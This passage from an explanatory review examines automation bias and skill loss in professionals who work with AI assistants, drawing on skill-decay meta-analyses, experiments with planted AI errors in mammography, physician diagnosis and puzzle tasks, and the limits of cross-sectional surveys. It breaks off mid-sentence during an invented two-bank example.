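# Automation bias and loss of skill in analysts who work with AI for years: the longitudinal evidence

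## What automation bias and deskilling are, and how each would show up over time

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. Deskilling is the loss of an ability that a person already had, through doing the task less or doing it differently. Engineers and psychologists worried about both problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed. The same worries now apply to analysts, whose job is to weigh evidence and report a judgement. Intelligence, security and financial analysts, for example, increasingly do this work with AI.

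A hypothetical bank analyst checks corporate customers for ties to people under sanctions. She used to read each company's ownership registers, court records and foreign press, then write a page that ended in a risk rating. Now an AI assistant reads the same documents and drafts the page, and she edits and signs it. Two things could go wrong over, say, five years. In the third year, the assistant reports that a shipping firm has no sanctioned owner. The register in the same folder lists one under a different spelling of the name, but she signs without opening it. In the fifth year, the assistant is offline for a week and she goes back to reading the registers herself. She fails to trace a chain of holding companies that would have taken her an afternoon when she was new to the job. Neither she nor anyone else had much reason to suspect a problem before that week.

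### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

In the shipping firm case, the analyst made an error of omission. She missed a problem because the machine did not flag it. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the machine. She would make one if the assistant confused a customer with a sanctioned namesake and she froze the account. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), whose *International AI Safety Report* reviews AI research for governments, count both as automation bias. They say it can happen when people overlook the cues that signal an error, or when they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

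Complacency, a related idea, means monitoring the system less than the job requires. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the review behind the usual definitions, Parasuraman and Manzey noted that researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, and proposed a single model centred on attention. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An analyst who never opens the register because eleven other files are waiting is complacent. If she opens it, sees the name and signs anyway because the assistant has rarely been wrong, she has monitored the system adequately but drawn the wrong conclusion, which is roughly how automation bias differs from complacency.

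In practice automation bias and complacency overlap, and researchers distinguish them in different ways. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, so the shipping firm would move to the other category under their definitions. They studied the first failure after a run of correct output, a situation that anyone who has worked with a good assistant for years also faces.

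Neither automation bias nor deskilling describes a person who relies on a good tool for good reasons. Suppose the assistant is wrong in one file out of 50, a check takes ten minutes, and the analyst's checks catch half of the errors. She then finds one error per hundred checks, which take about 17 hours. That may be a poor use of her time for routine customers, but it is worthwhile for an arms dealer. Skipping a check is a bias only if the evidence at hand or the stakes gave her a reason to look and the assistant's answer kept her from looking. So a high rate of agreement with the assistant proves little by itself, and how she handles the files it gets wrong is more informative.

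### Deskilling and the things that resemble it

A junior colleague who joined the bank in the third year and has never traced ownership by hand has no such skill to lose. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) calls this never-skilling, which means failing to acquire an ability because a machine did the task from the start. It also uses the term mis-skilling, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Questions on AI in education* (2026) describes as "learning the wrong lessons from flawed tools". Liu and colleagues, whose proposal JMIR described in 2026, see three routes to never-skilling: the AI supplies answers before the student has learned to reason, the student never learns when to trust an output, or the student cannot step back and monitor her own thinking. The second route is close to automation bias.

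Researchers can detect deskilling by following one person and comparing her scores with her earlier ones. Someone who never learned the skill shows no decline, so researchers can detect never-skilling only by comparing recruits with earlier recruits at the same stage.

Deskilling also differs from a temporary drop in effort. An analyst who knows that the assistant will read the file reads it less closely herself, but could read closely again tomorrow. She may also not know the current situation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described operators of manually controlled plants who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Anyone who has to take over without that preparation will do badly for reasons that have little to do with ability. If performance recovers after a morning's work, the drop probably wasn't a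 loss of skill. But a morning's work also retrains people, so Tatel and Ackerman, in *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), want researchers to separate what a person has retained from what she relearns during the test.

Analysts can lose some skills without harm. The usual comparison is with calculators, which people in the 1960s feared would ruin pupils' mathematics. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that those fears proved unfounded, but also that schools adapted their teaching to preserve the core skills. The calculator is therefore a poor argument for assuming that skills will survive without deliberate effort. Grover, a physician, would rather decide which skills to let go, which to keep at a baseline for safety, and which new ones to add for overseeing AI. The bank analyst can safely forget how to format the page,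 but she must remember how to trace ownership because she needs that skill to check the assistant.

### Why the two need different measurements

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with an AI assistant, and unaided performance is how well the same person does it without one. The two can move in opposite directions, as the invented numbers below illustrate. In each of three years, an analyst works through 100 files with the assistant and another 100, equally difficult, without it. The correct answer to every file is known. For simplicity, assume she never overrules the assistant when it is right.

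| Year | Files the assistant alone gets right | Assistant's errors that she corrects | Assisted: files right | Unaided: files right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 10 of 20 | 90 | 80 |
| 3 | 90 | 3 of 10 | 93 | 74 |
| 5 | 96 | 1 of 4 | 97 | 68 |

A manager who looks only at assisted work sees errors fall from ten to three, but all of that improvement comes from the model. Over the same years, the analyst goes from letting through half of the assistant's errors to letting through three quarters, and her unaided errors rise from 20 to 32.

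To measure automation bias, a researcher needs files on which the machine is known to be wrong, either because the truth came out later or because the researcher planted the mistake (a seeded error). Measuring deskilling requires having analysts work without the machine. Records of ordinary assisted work can't fill the last column, however many years they cover. The column of corrected errors is also ambiguous. A catch rate of one in four may mean that the analyst checks less, or that the four mistakes a better model still makes are harder to spot than the earlier twenty.

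*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, ranks deskilling as the most visible of the skill-related harms because scores that once showed competence will fall. But the decline shows up in scores only if testing continues. Trainees sit exams, while an analyst ten years into the job usually does not, and asking her about her skills is a weak substitute. According to *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026), professionals may be unaware of how far their skills have decayed, and practitioners often play the decay down.

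### From less practice to more reliance

In the proposed mechanism, automation bias and deskilling reinforce each other. When an AI takes over part of a task, the analyst practises that part less and loses skill at it. She needs the same skill to check the AI's work, so she catches fewer of its errors. She then relies on the AI more and practises even less.

This can happen without any laziness. In the earlier example, the analyst caught half of the assistant's errors, at about 17 hours per error found. If her checks come to catch only a quarter, the time per error found doubles to about 33 hours, so skipping checks becomes more reasonable as she gets worse at them. *AI as Teammate* makes the general point that each act of delegation may be sensible, even efficient, while the accumulated delegation erodes the skill.

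Bainbridge's paper, which concerned power stations, chemical plants and similar processes, already describes most of the loop. She argued that a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring may now be an inexperienced one, and may set the process swinging around its target when he takes over. Mental skills decay too, because how readily people retrieve knowledge depends on how often they use it, and working knowledge of a process develops only through use and feedback. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could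 not be expected to have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in human training, because they rarely need a human to step in.

Bainbridge reasoned from engineering practice and earlier studies and did not test the whole chain. Her operators watched dials, whereas the bank analyst handles the evidence, or at least a summary of it, many times a day and may well lose less skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think the argument applies more strongly to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and leave the user to approve them. They argue that overseeing such a system requires the same capacities that long use of AI degrades. This is a position paper, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

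Researchers also disagree about which comes first. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, found some papers that treat over-reliance as the cause of deskilling and others that treat it as the consequence. Both could be right if over-reliance and deskilling reinforce each other.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 data points from 53 articles on how much skill people lose when they don't use what they learned. The loss was close to zero right after training but reached 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average person below about 92% of the freshly trained. The loss was greater for cognitive tasks than for physical ones, and greater for accuracy than for speed. Both findings are worrying for analysts, whose work is cognitive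 and depends on accuracy. However, 88% of the data points came from laboratory studies, and experienced professionals have had a lot of overlearning, or practice beyond first mastery, which appears to be the best protection.

Tatel and Ackerman had far more material, 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and estimated a monthly rate of loss. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations per month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for measures that mix the two. The estimated loss is linear, so the second half goes in about the same time as the first. In the dissertation behind the article, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, Tatel (2023) estimated that people lose the whole gain in between one and two and a half years.

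These rates apply only loosely to analysts. Tatel defines a procedural skill as a learned action with a non-verbal motor component, such as inserting a breathing tube or steering a drone, and excludes anything that a multiple-choice test could measure. The people in these studies had also stopped or nearly stopped using the skill, while an analyst with an assistant still does part of the task. The time scale of months to a few years may still apply. Even at the full rate for accuracy, three months without practice would lower accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be missed in a study of a few dozen people. Automation bias, by contrast, can appear in the first session, and it might then grow as trust builds or shrink after the machine makes a mistake.

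### The rival prediction: people learn from the machine

If knowledge develops through use and feedback, an assistant that explains its ratings could supply feedback on every file. An analyst who forms her own view before comparing it with the assistant's draft would get hundreds of worked examples a year, and her unaided performance should rise. The optimists in Natali and colleagues' review liken AI to the stethoscope, which extended what physicians could do, and the reviewers accept that AI can train people if designers build it for that purpose. A researcher quoted in JMIR reported "sparks of potential upskilling" where the AI required mental effort from learners, but an assistant that hands over a finished page does not require that effort.

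Recruiters, who weigh evidence about applicants, describe both effects in interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026). Some had used ChatGPT to learn on the job. But AI tools had also changed the rubrics for judging applicants in ways that one recruiter "didn't notice", and the researchers argue that such changes can erode the skill of deciding when to delegate. The interviews relied on recollection, and the researchers did not test the recruiters.

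The same person may also gain skill and then lose it. *SCAN* (2026), a framework for dividing tasks between people and generative AI, describes a user who at first knows a little about a task, completes it with the AI's help and learns in the process. Once she knows the task well, she is content to hand it over, stops practising, and slips back to needing help. Her skill would then rise and fall repeatedly, and researchers who measured it only twice could mistake a single rise or fall for the long-term trend.

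### How good the evidence is

Many people worry that AI erodes skills, but few studies have measured whether it does. In a survey of US health workers that Scientific American reported, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Natali and colleagues searched systematically for work on AI and deskilling in medicine and ended up with 22 papers. Six reported interviews, and the other sixteen were reviews, essays and opinion pieces.

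Bengio and colleagues are more confident about automation bias than about skill loss. They treat automation bias as documented, with evidence accumulating for generative AI, though its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The evidence for automation bias is stronger partly because researchers can measure it in a laboratory in an afternoon. For skill loss, Bengio and colleagues cite one clinical study, in which doctors' unaided detection rate in colonoscopy fell by about 6 percentage points after some months with AI, and they describe research on AI use and critical thinking as being at an early stage. They say the shortage of long-term evidence makes it hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change in how people decide.

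## How often people accept wrong machine advice in single-session experiments

Published rates of automation bias in single-session experiments range from about 4% to about 80%. Part of that range reflects real differences between people and tasks, but a surprising amount comes from the researchers' choice of denominator.

### How one rate is computed

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. A control group of 121 worked alone. The other 238 could open a chat window with GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer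 to the rest, always with a short explanation and in a confident tone.

When the model was set to be wrong, participants opened the chat for 52.8% of the puzzles and gave the model's wrong answer in 79.8% of those, or about 42% of all such puzzles. The same behaviour is reflected in the scores. People with a faulty model solved 31.5% of the puzzles, about 14 percentage points less than the control group's 45.8%.

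The loss is much smaller than 42 points because the control group got more than half of the puzzles wrong without help. Someone who would have answered ten cents anyway, and then reads ten cents in the chat, counts as following wrong advice, but the advice does not lower her score. If the people who copied would otherwise have done as well as the control group, copying would have lowered the score by about 19 points (42% of 45.8). The actual loss was even smaller, perhaps because people opened the chat mostly for puzzles they could not solve.

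Participants solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the model was right, almost 40 points more than when it was wrong. Compared with working alone, good advice raised accuracy by 25 points and bad advice lowered it by 14. The harm from bad advice was therefore 14 points, which should not be confused with the gap of almost 40 points or with the share of trials in which participants followed wrong advice, which was also about 40%.

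Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They want to distinguish this from older concepts such as automation bias, though counting copied answers can't distinguish the two. People with access to the model rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 in the control group, even though about half of the model's answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not detectably less confident.

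### Company tables and enemy aircraft

The puzzles have little to do with anyone's job. The task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a financial analyst's. The researchers paid 2,784 online crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Four of the seven screens that counted towards the results showed a wrong figure.

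Participants accepted between 18% and 69% of the errors, depending on the type. They caught 82% of the figures with garbled digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or row, but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules, which were shown at the bottom of every screen. It is doubtful that the 69% acceptance rate for rule violations reflects automation bias, because people who don't understand a rule will accept bad figures and reject good ones even without a machine. In another table, the suggested figure was correct, but seeing this required knowing two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly.

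Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found the lowest rates. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

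In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. But the advice was correct in about half of those trials, so these rates understate how often people followed wrong advice when they got it. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. These figures are still on the low side, because people whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to a wrong one. This affects the public's figure most, since they got only 52% of their practice trials right, when guessing would give 50%, while the cadets got 77%. People who are guessing also have good reason to take advice from a system described, in some cases, as having "undergone extensive testing".

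Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This comparison deserves little weight because keeping one's first answer counted as rejection. The tally also covers 516 trials for the cadets, about the number expected if it included every easier trial with AI advice. If it did, many of these "rejections" came from cadets who had no reason to change their answer because it was already right and matched the advice.

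The human adviser influenced people almost as much as the AI did. Across all trials, cadets changed their answer 6.5% of the time after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. Members of the public changed theirs 12.1% of the time after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice. Some of what researchers record as automation bias may be a general tendency to take advice.

### Radiologists and physicians

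Much of the evidence on experts comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, singles out *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) as the clearest estimate. In that experiment, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

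The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, a drop of 60 points. Accuracy fell 57 points for the moderately experienced, from 81.3% to 24.8%, and 37 points for the very experienced, from 82.3% to 45.5%. Like the 40-point difference in Shaw and Nave's experiment, these drops are measured against accuracy with good advice, so they probably overstate the loss compared with reading without advice.

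AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in Milan in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues directly counted how often readers followed altered AI advice. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of a real AI system's grades by one category. When readers saw an altered grade before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). The two least experienced readers followed it in 25 of 60 cases (41.7%), and the two most experienced in 18 of 60 (30.0%). This fits what Dratsch and colleagues found, but a difference of seven cases would be weak evidence on its own.

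In both of these experiments the machine gave a wrong grade. A more recent experiment also covered errors of omission. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a test set of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. For the missed cancers, sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers catch) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Unassisted readers therefore caught nearly twice as many of these cancers, a difference of 32 percentage points, which Hall's summary describes as "32 percent higher" sensitivity.

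False alarms seem to have done less harm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers think readers may dismiss them, and want vendors to concentrate on reducing misses. A reader can examine and reject a spot that the AI wrongly flags, but a miss gives her nothing to examine. The same should hold for the bank analyst, who has a reason to check when an assistant wrongly links a customer to a sanctioned person but not when it leaves out an owner.

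For language models, the most relevant trial on professionals is Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output critically, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Independent physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points.

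Nobody in this trial worked without AI, so the 14 points again compare bad advice with good advice. They are also averaged over all six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The trial's summary does not give the share of wrong recommendations that physicians adopted, so there is no rate to compare with Pesapane's 36%.

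The table lists the results by what they measure. A dash means that the published figures don't allow the calculation.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | How often people followed wrong advice | Loss when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | 238 people with AI, 121 without | About half | 80% if they consulted it, 42% overall | 14 points against no AI, 40 against good advice |
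| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowd workers | 4 of 7 | 18% to 69%, by type of error | – |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 members of the public | About half | 8% and 18% | – |
| Dratsch's radiologists, from *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | – | 37 to 60 points against good advice |
| Pesapane's radiologists, from AuntMinnieEurope | 6 radiologists | 30% | 36% | – |
| Missed cancers, from AuntMinnie | Radiologists | 28 of 60 | – | 32 points of sensitivity against no AI |
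| Qazi's physicians | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 | – | 14 points against good advice, over all six cases |

### What raises and lowers the rate

Beck and colleagues tested the effect of effort by randomly requiring half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it. Those who had to type objected less often and let more errors through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that extra effort discourages people from correcting an AI. That is accurate, but the typing also discouraged mistaken objections, and overall accuracy was no lower. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without, and the two were indistinguishable after adjustment. Overruling the assistant takes more work for the analyst at the bank, who may have to trace a chain of companies and then defend her finding to a colleague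 who has the assistant's tidy page in front of him.

**Expertise.** More experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better in both mammography experiments that compared them, but even the most experienced followed a good deal of it. General ability may help too. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were much less likely to copy a wrong answer, but this link disappeared in their second. Knowledge about AI offers limited protection. The physicians in Qazi's trial had all taken the AI course and still followed some wrong advice. The West Point cadets knew more about AI than the public and made fewer errors, but in the researchers' model neither AI background nor skill at the task predicted who would follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suspect that the cadets' training made the difference, but the experiment can't identify the cause.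 The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was said to be still under way, a distinction the public did not make.

People who trust AI more are more likely to follow its mistakes. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, a person one standard deviation above the average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of copying a wrong answer. In Beck's experiment, crowd workers who viewed AI less favourably caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also objected to more correct suggestions. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways. Scepticism also helps more when four suggestions in seven are wrong. With an assistant that errs once in 50 files, the mistaken objections could easily outnumber the errors caught.

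Shaw and Nave gave half of the 485 people in their second experiment only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without AI, this cut the share of correct answers from 46.9% to 32.6%. Yet people who opened the AI chat copied wrong answers about as often under time pressure (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). However, a deadline for one puzzle does not closely resemble a workload in which several tasks compete for attention, the condition under which Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency.

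Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the top tenth, but it made no difference. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, in which half of the participants received a 20-cent bonus and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% for the other participants. Because the bonus and the feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback seems the more likely cause because the bonus in Beck's experiment didn't help, though only a tenth of participants could win that bonus, and some of the tables may have been too hard for motivation to matter. Analysts seldom get such feedback, and may learn only years later, or never, that a customer they cleared had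 a sanctioned owner.

None of these experiments tested accountability in its usual sense, which is having to justify a judgement to someone who can find fault with it. They made small payments to strangers, so we can infer little from them about how analysts behave when they have to sign their work.

**Warnings and explanations.** Pesapane's radiologists followed 17.8% of the altered grades, half the earlier rate, when the system also displayed a heatmap of the regions that had influenced its output. The heatmaps came in the last of three sessions, after the same readers had worked with the faulty AI once, so practice may account for some of the improvement. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, in which three of six recommendations again contained planted errors.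 Half of the physicians saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light probably works partly by showing physicians which answers to doubt, but it is also machine advice, and relying on it does not make them better at noticing errors themselves.

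A common recommendation is to have people commit to an opinion before they see the machine's, but the Milan experiment gives this only modest support. Radiologists who made a first assessment and then saw an altered grade from the machine wrongly revised a correct reading towards it in 33.9% of cases, only slightly below the 36.1% for those who saw the grade first.

### Whether the rates hold for experts at their own work

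Most participants in this kind of research do tasks that are not part of their job. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, asked whether that explains why studies disagree. They reviewed experiments on explainable AI (systems that give reasons for their recommendations) and sorted them by who took part and what the task was. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

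The studies that found automation bias relied heavily on crowd workers, who did tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Two more studies used people with medical knowledge but gave them an unfamiliar task, such as labelling articles by topic. Three studies gave experts a task from their own work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also gave experts a task that fitted their work. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in earlier studies could come from participants who had no reason to check the advice properly.

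If the survey's conclusion is right, the rates for puzzles and emissions tables are weak evidence about professional analysts. But the support for that conclusion is suggestive at best. The survey's list of nine studies includes one study twice, and a dozen or so studies are too few to separate causes that occur together. The experts differed from the crowd workers in knowledge, motivation and familiarity with the task. Many of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than statements about the present. The survey also compares whether studies found bias, without putting their rates on a common scale.

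The mammography experiments show that expertise and a familiar task are not enough to make the bias small. Breast radiologists read mammograms all day, yet they still followed about a third of the altered grades in Milan and missed many more cancers when the AI had missed them. No patient would go untreated because of a wrong grade in a test set, so the same radiologists may check more carefully in the clinic. An experiment that varied only the consequences, with the same experts and images, would settle this, but none of the experiments described here did so.

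The other big difference between the laboratory and the office is how often the machine is wrong. In the experiments in the table, between 30% and 57% of the advice was wrong, because researchers need enough errors to count. Pesapane and colleagues therefore say their results show that the vulnerability exists and can be changed, and warn against using them to estimate how often it occurs in real screening. The share of all cases in which people accept wrong advice is surely higher in the laboratory than in the office. If the bank's assistant is wrong in one file in 50 and the analyst accepts 36% of its errors, fewer than one file in 100 goes wrong for this reason.

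But people could well accept a larger share of the machine's errors in the office than in the laboratory. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The analyst who has signed 49 good pages in a row has less reason to stay alert than a person who meets a mistake every second or third case. If 2% of her drafts were faulty and she accepted 80% of those, only 1.6% of files would contain an error, but four in five of the assistant's mistakes would enter the bank's records under her name.

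The laboratory figures are biased in both directions, and no simple correction converts them into a workplace rate. They show that trained people working on familiar material will sometimes accept an answer they could have recognised as wrong. A reasonable starting guess is that a professional with no special safeguards will accept about a third of the machine's plausible errors, though this estimate rests mainly on data from six radiologists.

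### What happens after the first session

Beck and colleagues review earlier studies in which people relied more on a system when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses, and others in which people turned against an algorithm after watching it fail, even though it outperformed humans. In their own experiment, half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions first and half saw three correct ones, but this made no difference to how they handled the next seven. Ten screens may be too few to change people's views of AI.

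An analyst who accepts 36% of wrong advice on her first day may not keep doing so over thousands of pieces of advice. Her rate could fall if she learns where her assistant tends to make mistakes, for instance on names transliterated from Russian, and checks those places closely. It could rise if she checks less and less, since she rarely hears about the errors she let through and would have little reason to check more. It might also settle within a few weeks and stay there.

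## Why comparing heavy and light users at one moment cannot show skill loss

Some of the best-known evidence on AI and thinking skills is cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different people at one moment. This is much quicker than a longitudinal study, which measures the same people, or the same workplace, repeatedly and is slow and expensive. But even if a cross-sectional study finds that heavy AI users reason worse than people who hardly use it, it cannot show that anyone lost a skill, because nobody measured the skill beforehand.

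### Two surveys on AI and critical thinking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each participant described three tasks they had done with it, for a total of 936 usable examples. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and whether six mental activities, from recalling facts to evaluating quality, had taken more or less effort than without AI. They also rated their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own.

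Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Between 55% (for evaluation) and 79% (for comprehension) said that AI had reduced their effort. The odds of reporting critical thinking were about half as high for each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, and about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability.

In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people reported less critical thinking on tasks they trusted the AI to do, which may be sensible if the AI does those tasks well. The survey did not test skill, and Lee and colleagues write that their analysis does not establish causation. They also found that participants sometimes confused less effort in general with less critical thinking. Nor did the survey compare heavy users with light ones, since every participant was a regular user and the statistical models did not include frequency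 of use. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that relying too much on tools such as ChatGPT went with weaker critical thinking.

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, examined how the amount of AI use relates to critical thinking. He recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media and gave them a 23-item questionnaire, answered mostly on a six-point scale. "AI tools" included virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, so the results concern more than chatbots. People who used AI more had lower critical thinking scores. The correlation was −0.49, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, but another table in the article gives −0.68 for the same two variables. AI use statistically accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores under the first figure and almost half under the second.

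According to the article, the questionnaire drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people work through reasoning problems. But all eight critical thinking items in the printed questionnaire are self-reports, such as how often people compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Four concern information or recommendations from AI tools, such as how often people question the motives behind this output. Someone who uses a tool daily because she trusts it will probably score low on these four items, however well she reasons about other things. Part of the correlation may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

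Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another, and he stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the corrected article still gives the same figures for the effect of education on critical thinking and on "deep thinking activities", which was a separate question, so at least one set is probably wrong.

Later papers describe these results differently. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) cites Gerlich for a link between frequent AI use and lower critical thinking *ability*, though it calls the overall question open. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) is more accurate, listing Gerlich's outcome as self-reported critical thinking and Lee's as perceived critical thinking and effort.

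Self-ratings contain some information but can be badly wrong. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) found that people's answers to a questionnaire on how critically they use AI were linked to how accurately they judged claims in a fact-checking task. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, which is all a survey would have recorded, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate on all five manoeuvres.

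Replacing the self-ratings with a real test would solve only part of the problem. *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that relatively few studies compare people's everyday AI habits with an objective measure of their unaided reasoning, and it adds one. Such a test measures how well people reason now, so it can't show how well they reasoned before they had AI.

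### Who becomes a heavy user

People choose how much to use AI, or their employers choose for them, and either choice may depend on skill. Lee's participants gave reasons that suggest this. Some doubted they could do a task alone, such as writing a legal letter, and accepted the AI's output by default. Another 44 of the 319 said they lacked time to think critically, including a sales representative who had to reach a daily quota or risk losing the job. In cases like these, the self-doubt or the workload may well have come before the reliance on AI, but a survey would still find that people who rely on AI think less critically.

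Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured. In Gerlich's data, people with more education used AI less (a correlation of −0.34) and had higher critical thinking scores (+0.34). Holding education constant shrinks the main correlation from −0.49 to about −0.42, so education explains only a small part of it. The rest could reflect an effect of AI or how well people reasoned before they started using it, which Gerlich did not measure.

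Gerlich also tested whether cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a device, explains the relationship between AI use and critical thinking. His analysis attributes about 60% of the relationship to offloading. But the analysis only divides up correlations between answers that people gave at the same time, so it cannot show that AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens thinking. The data would fit the reverse order equally well, with people who dislike weighing evidence offloading more of that work and therefore using more AI.

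The invented numbers below show how far such a comparison can mislead. Two banks give their analysts an assistant. Each bank tests all its analysts on 100 files without the assistant, once before introducing it and once two years later. No analysts leave between the tests.

| Group | Score before the assistant | Score two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bank, heavy users | 71 | 70 | −1 |
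| First bank, light users | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Second bank, heavy users | 84 | 76 | −8 |
| Second bank, light users | 76 | 76 | 0 |

At the first bank, analysts who found the registers difficult welcomed the assistant most. A researcher who tests everyone once, after two years, finds that heavy users score 8 points lower than light users. She may report that AI lowered their scores by 8 points, but 7 points of that gap existed before anyone had the assistant.

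At the second bank, the best analysts were the keenest to try new tools, so the heavy users started 8 points ahead of the light users. They have since lost 8 points. Because the loss cancels out their lead, the same researcher finds no difference between the two groups and may wrongly report that the assistant does no harm.

The arithmetic is the same at both banks:

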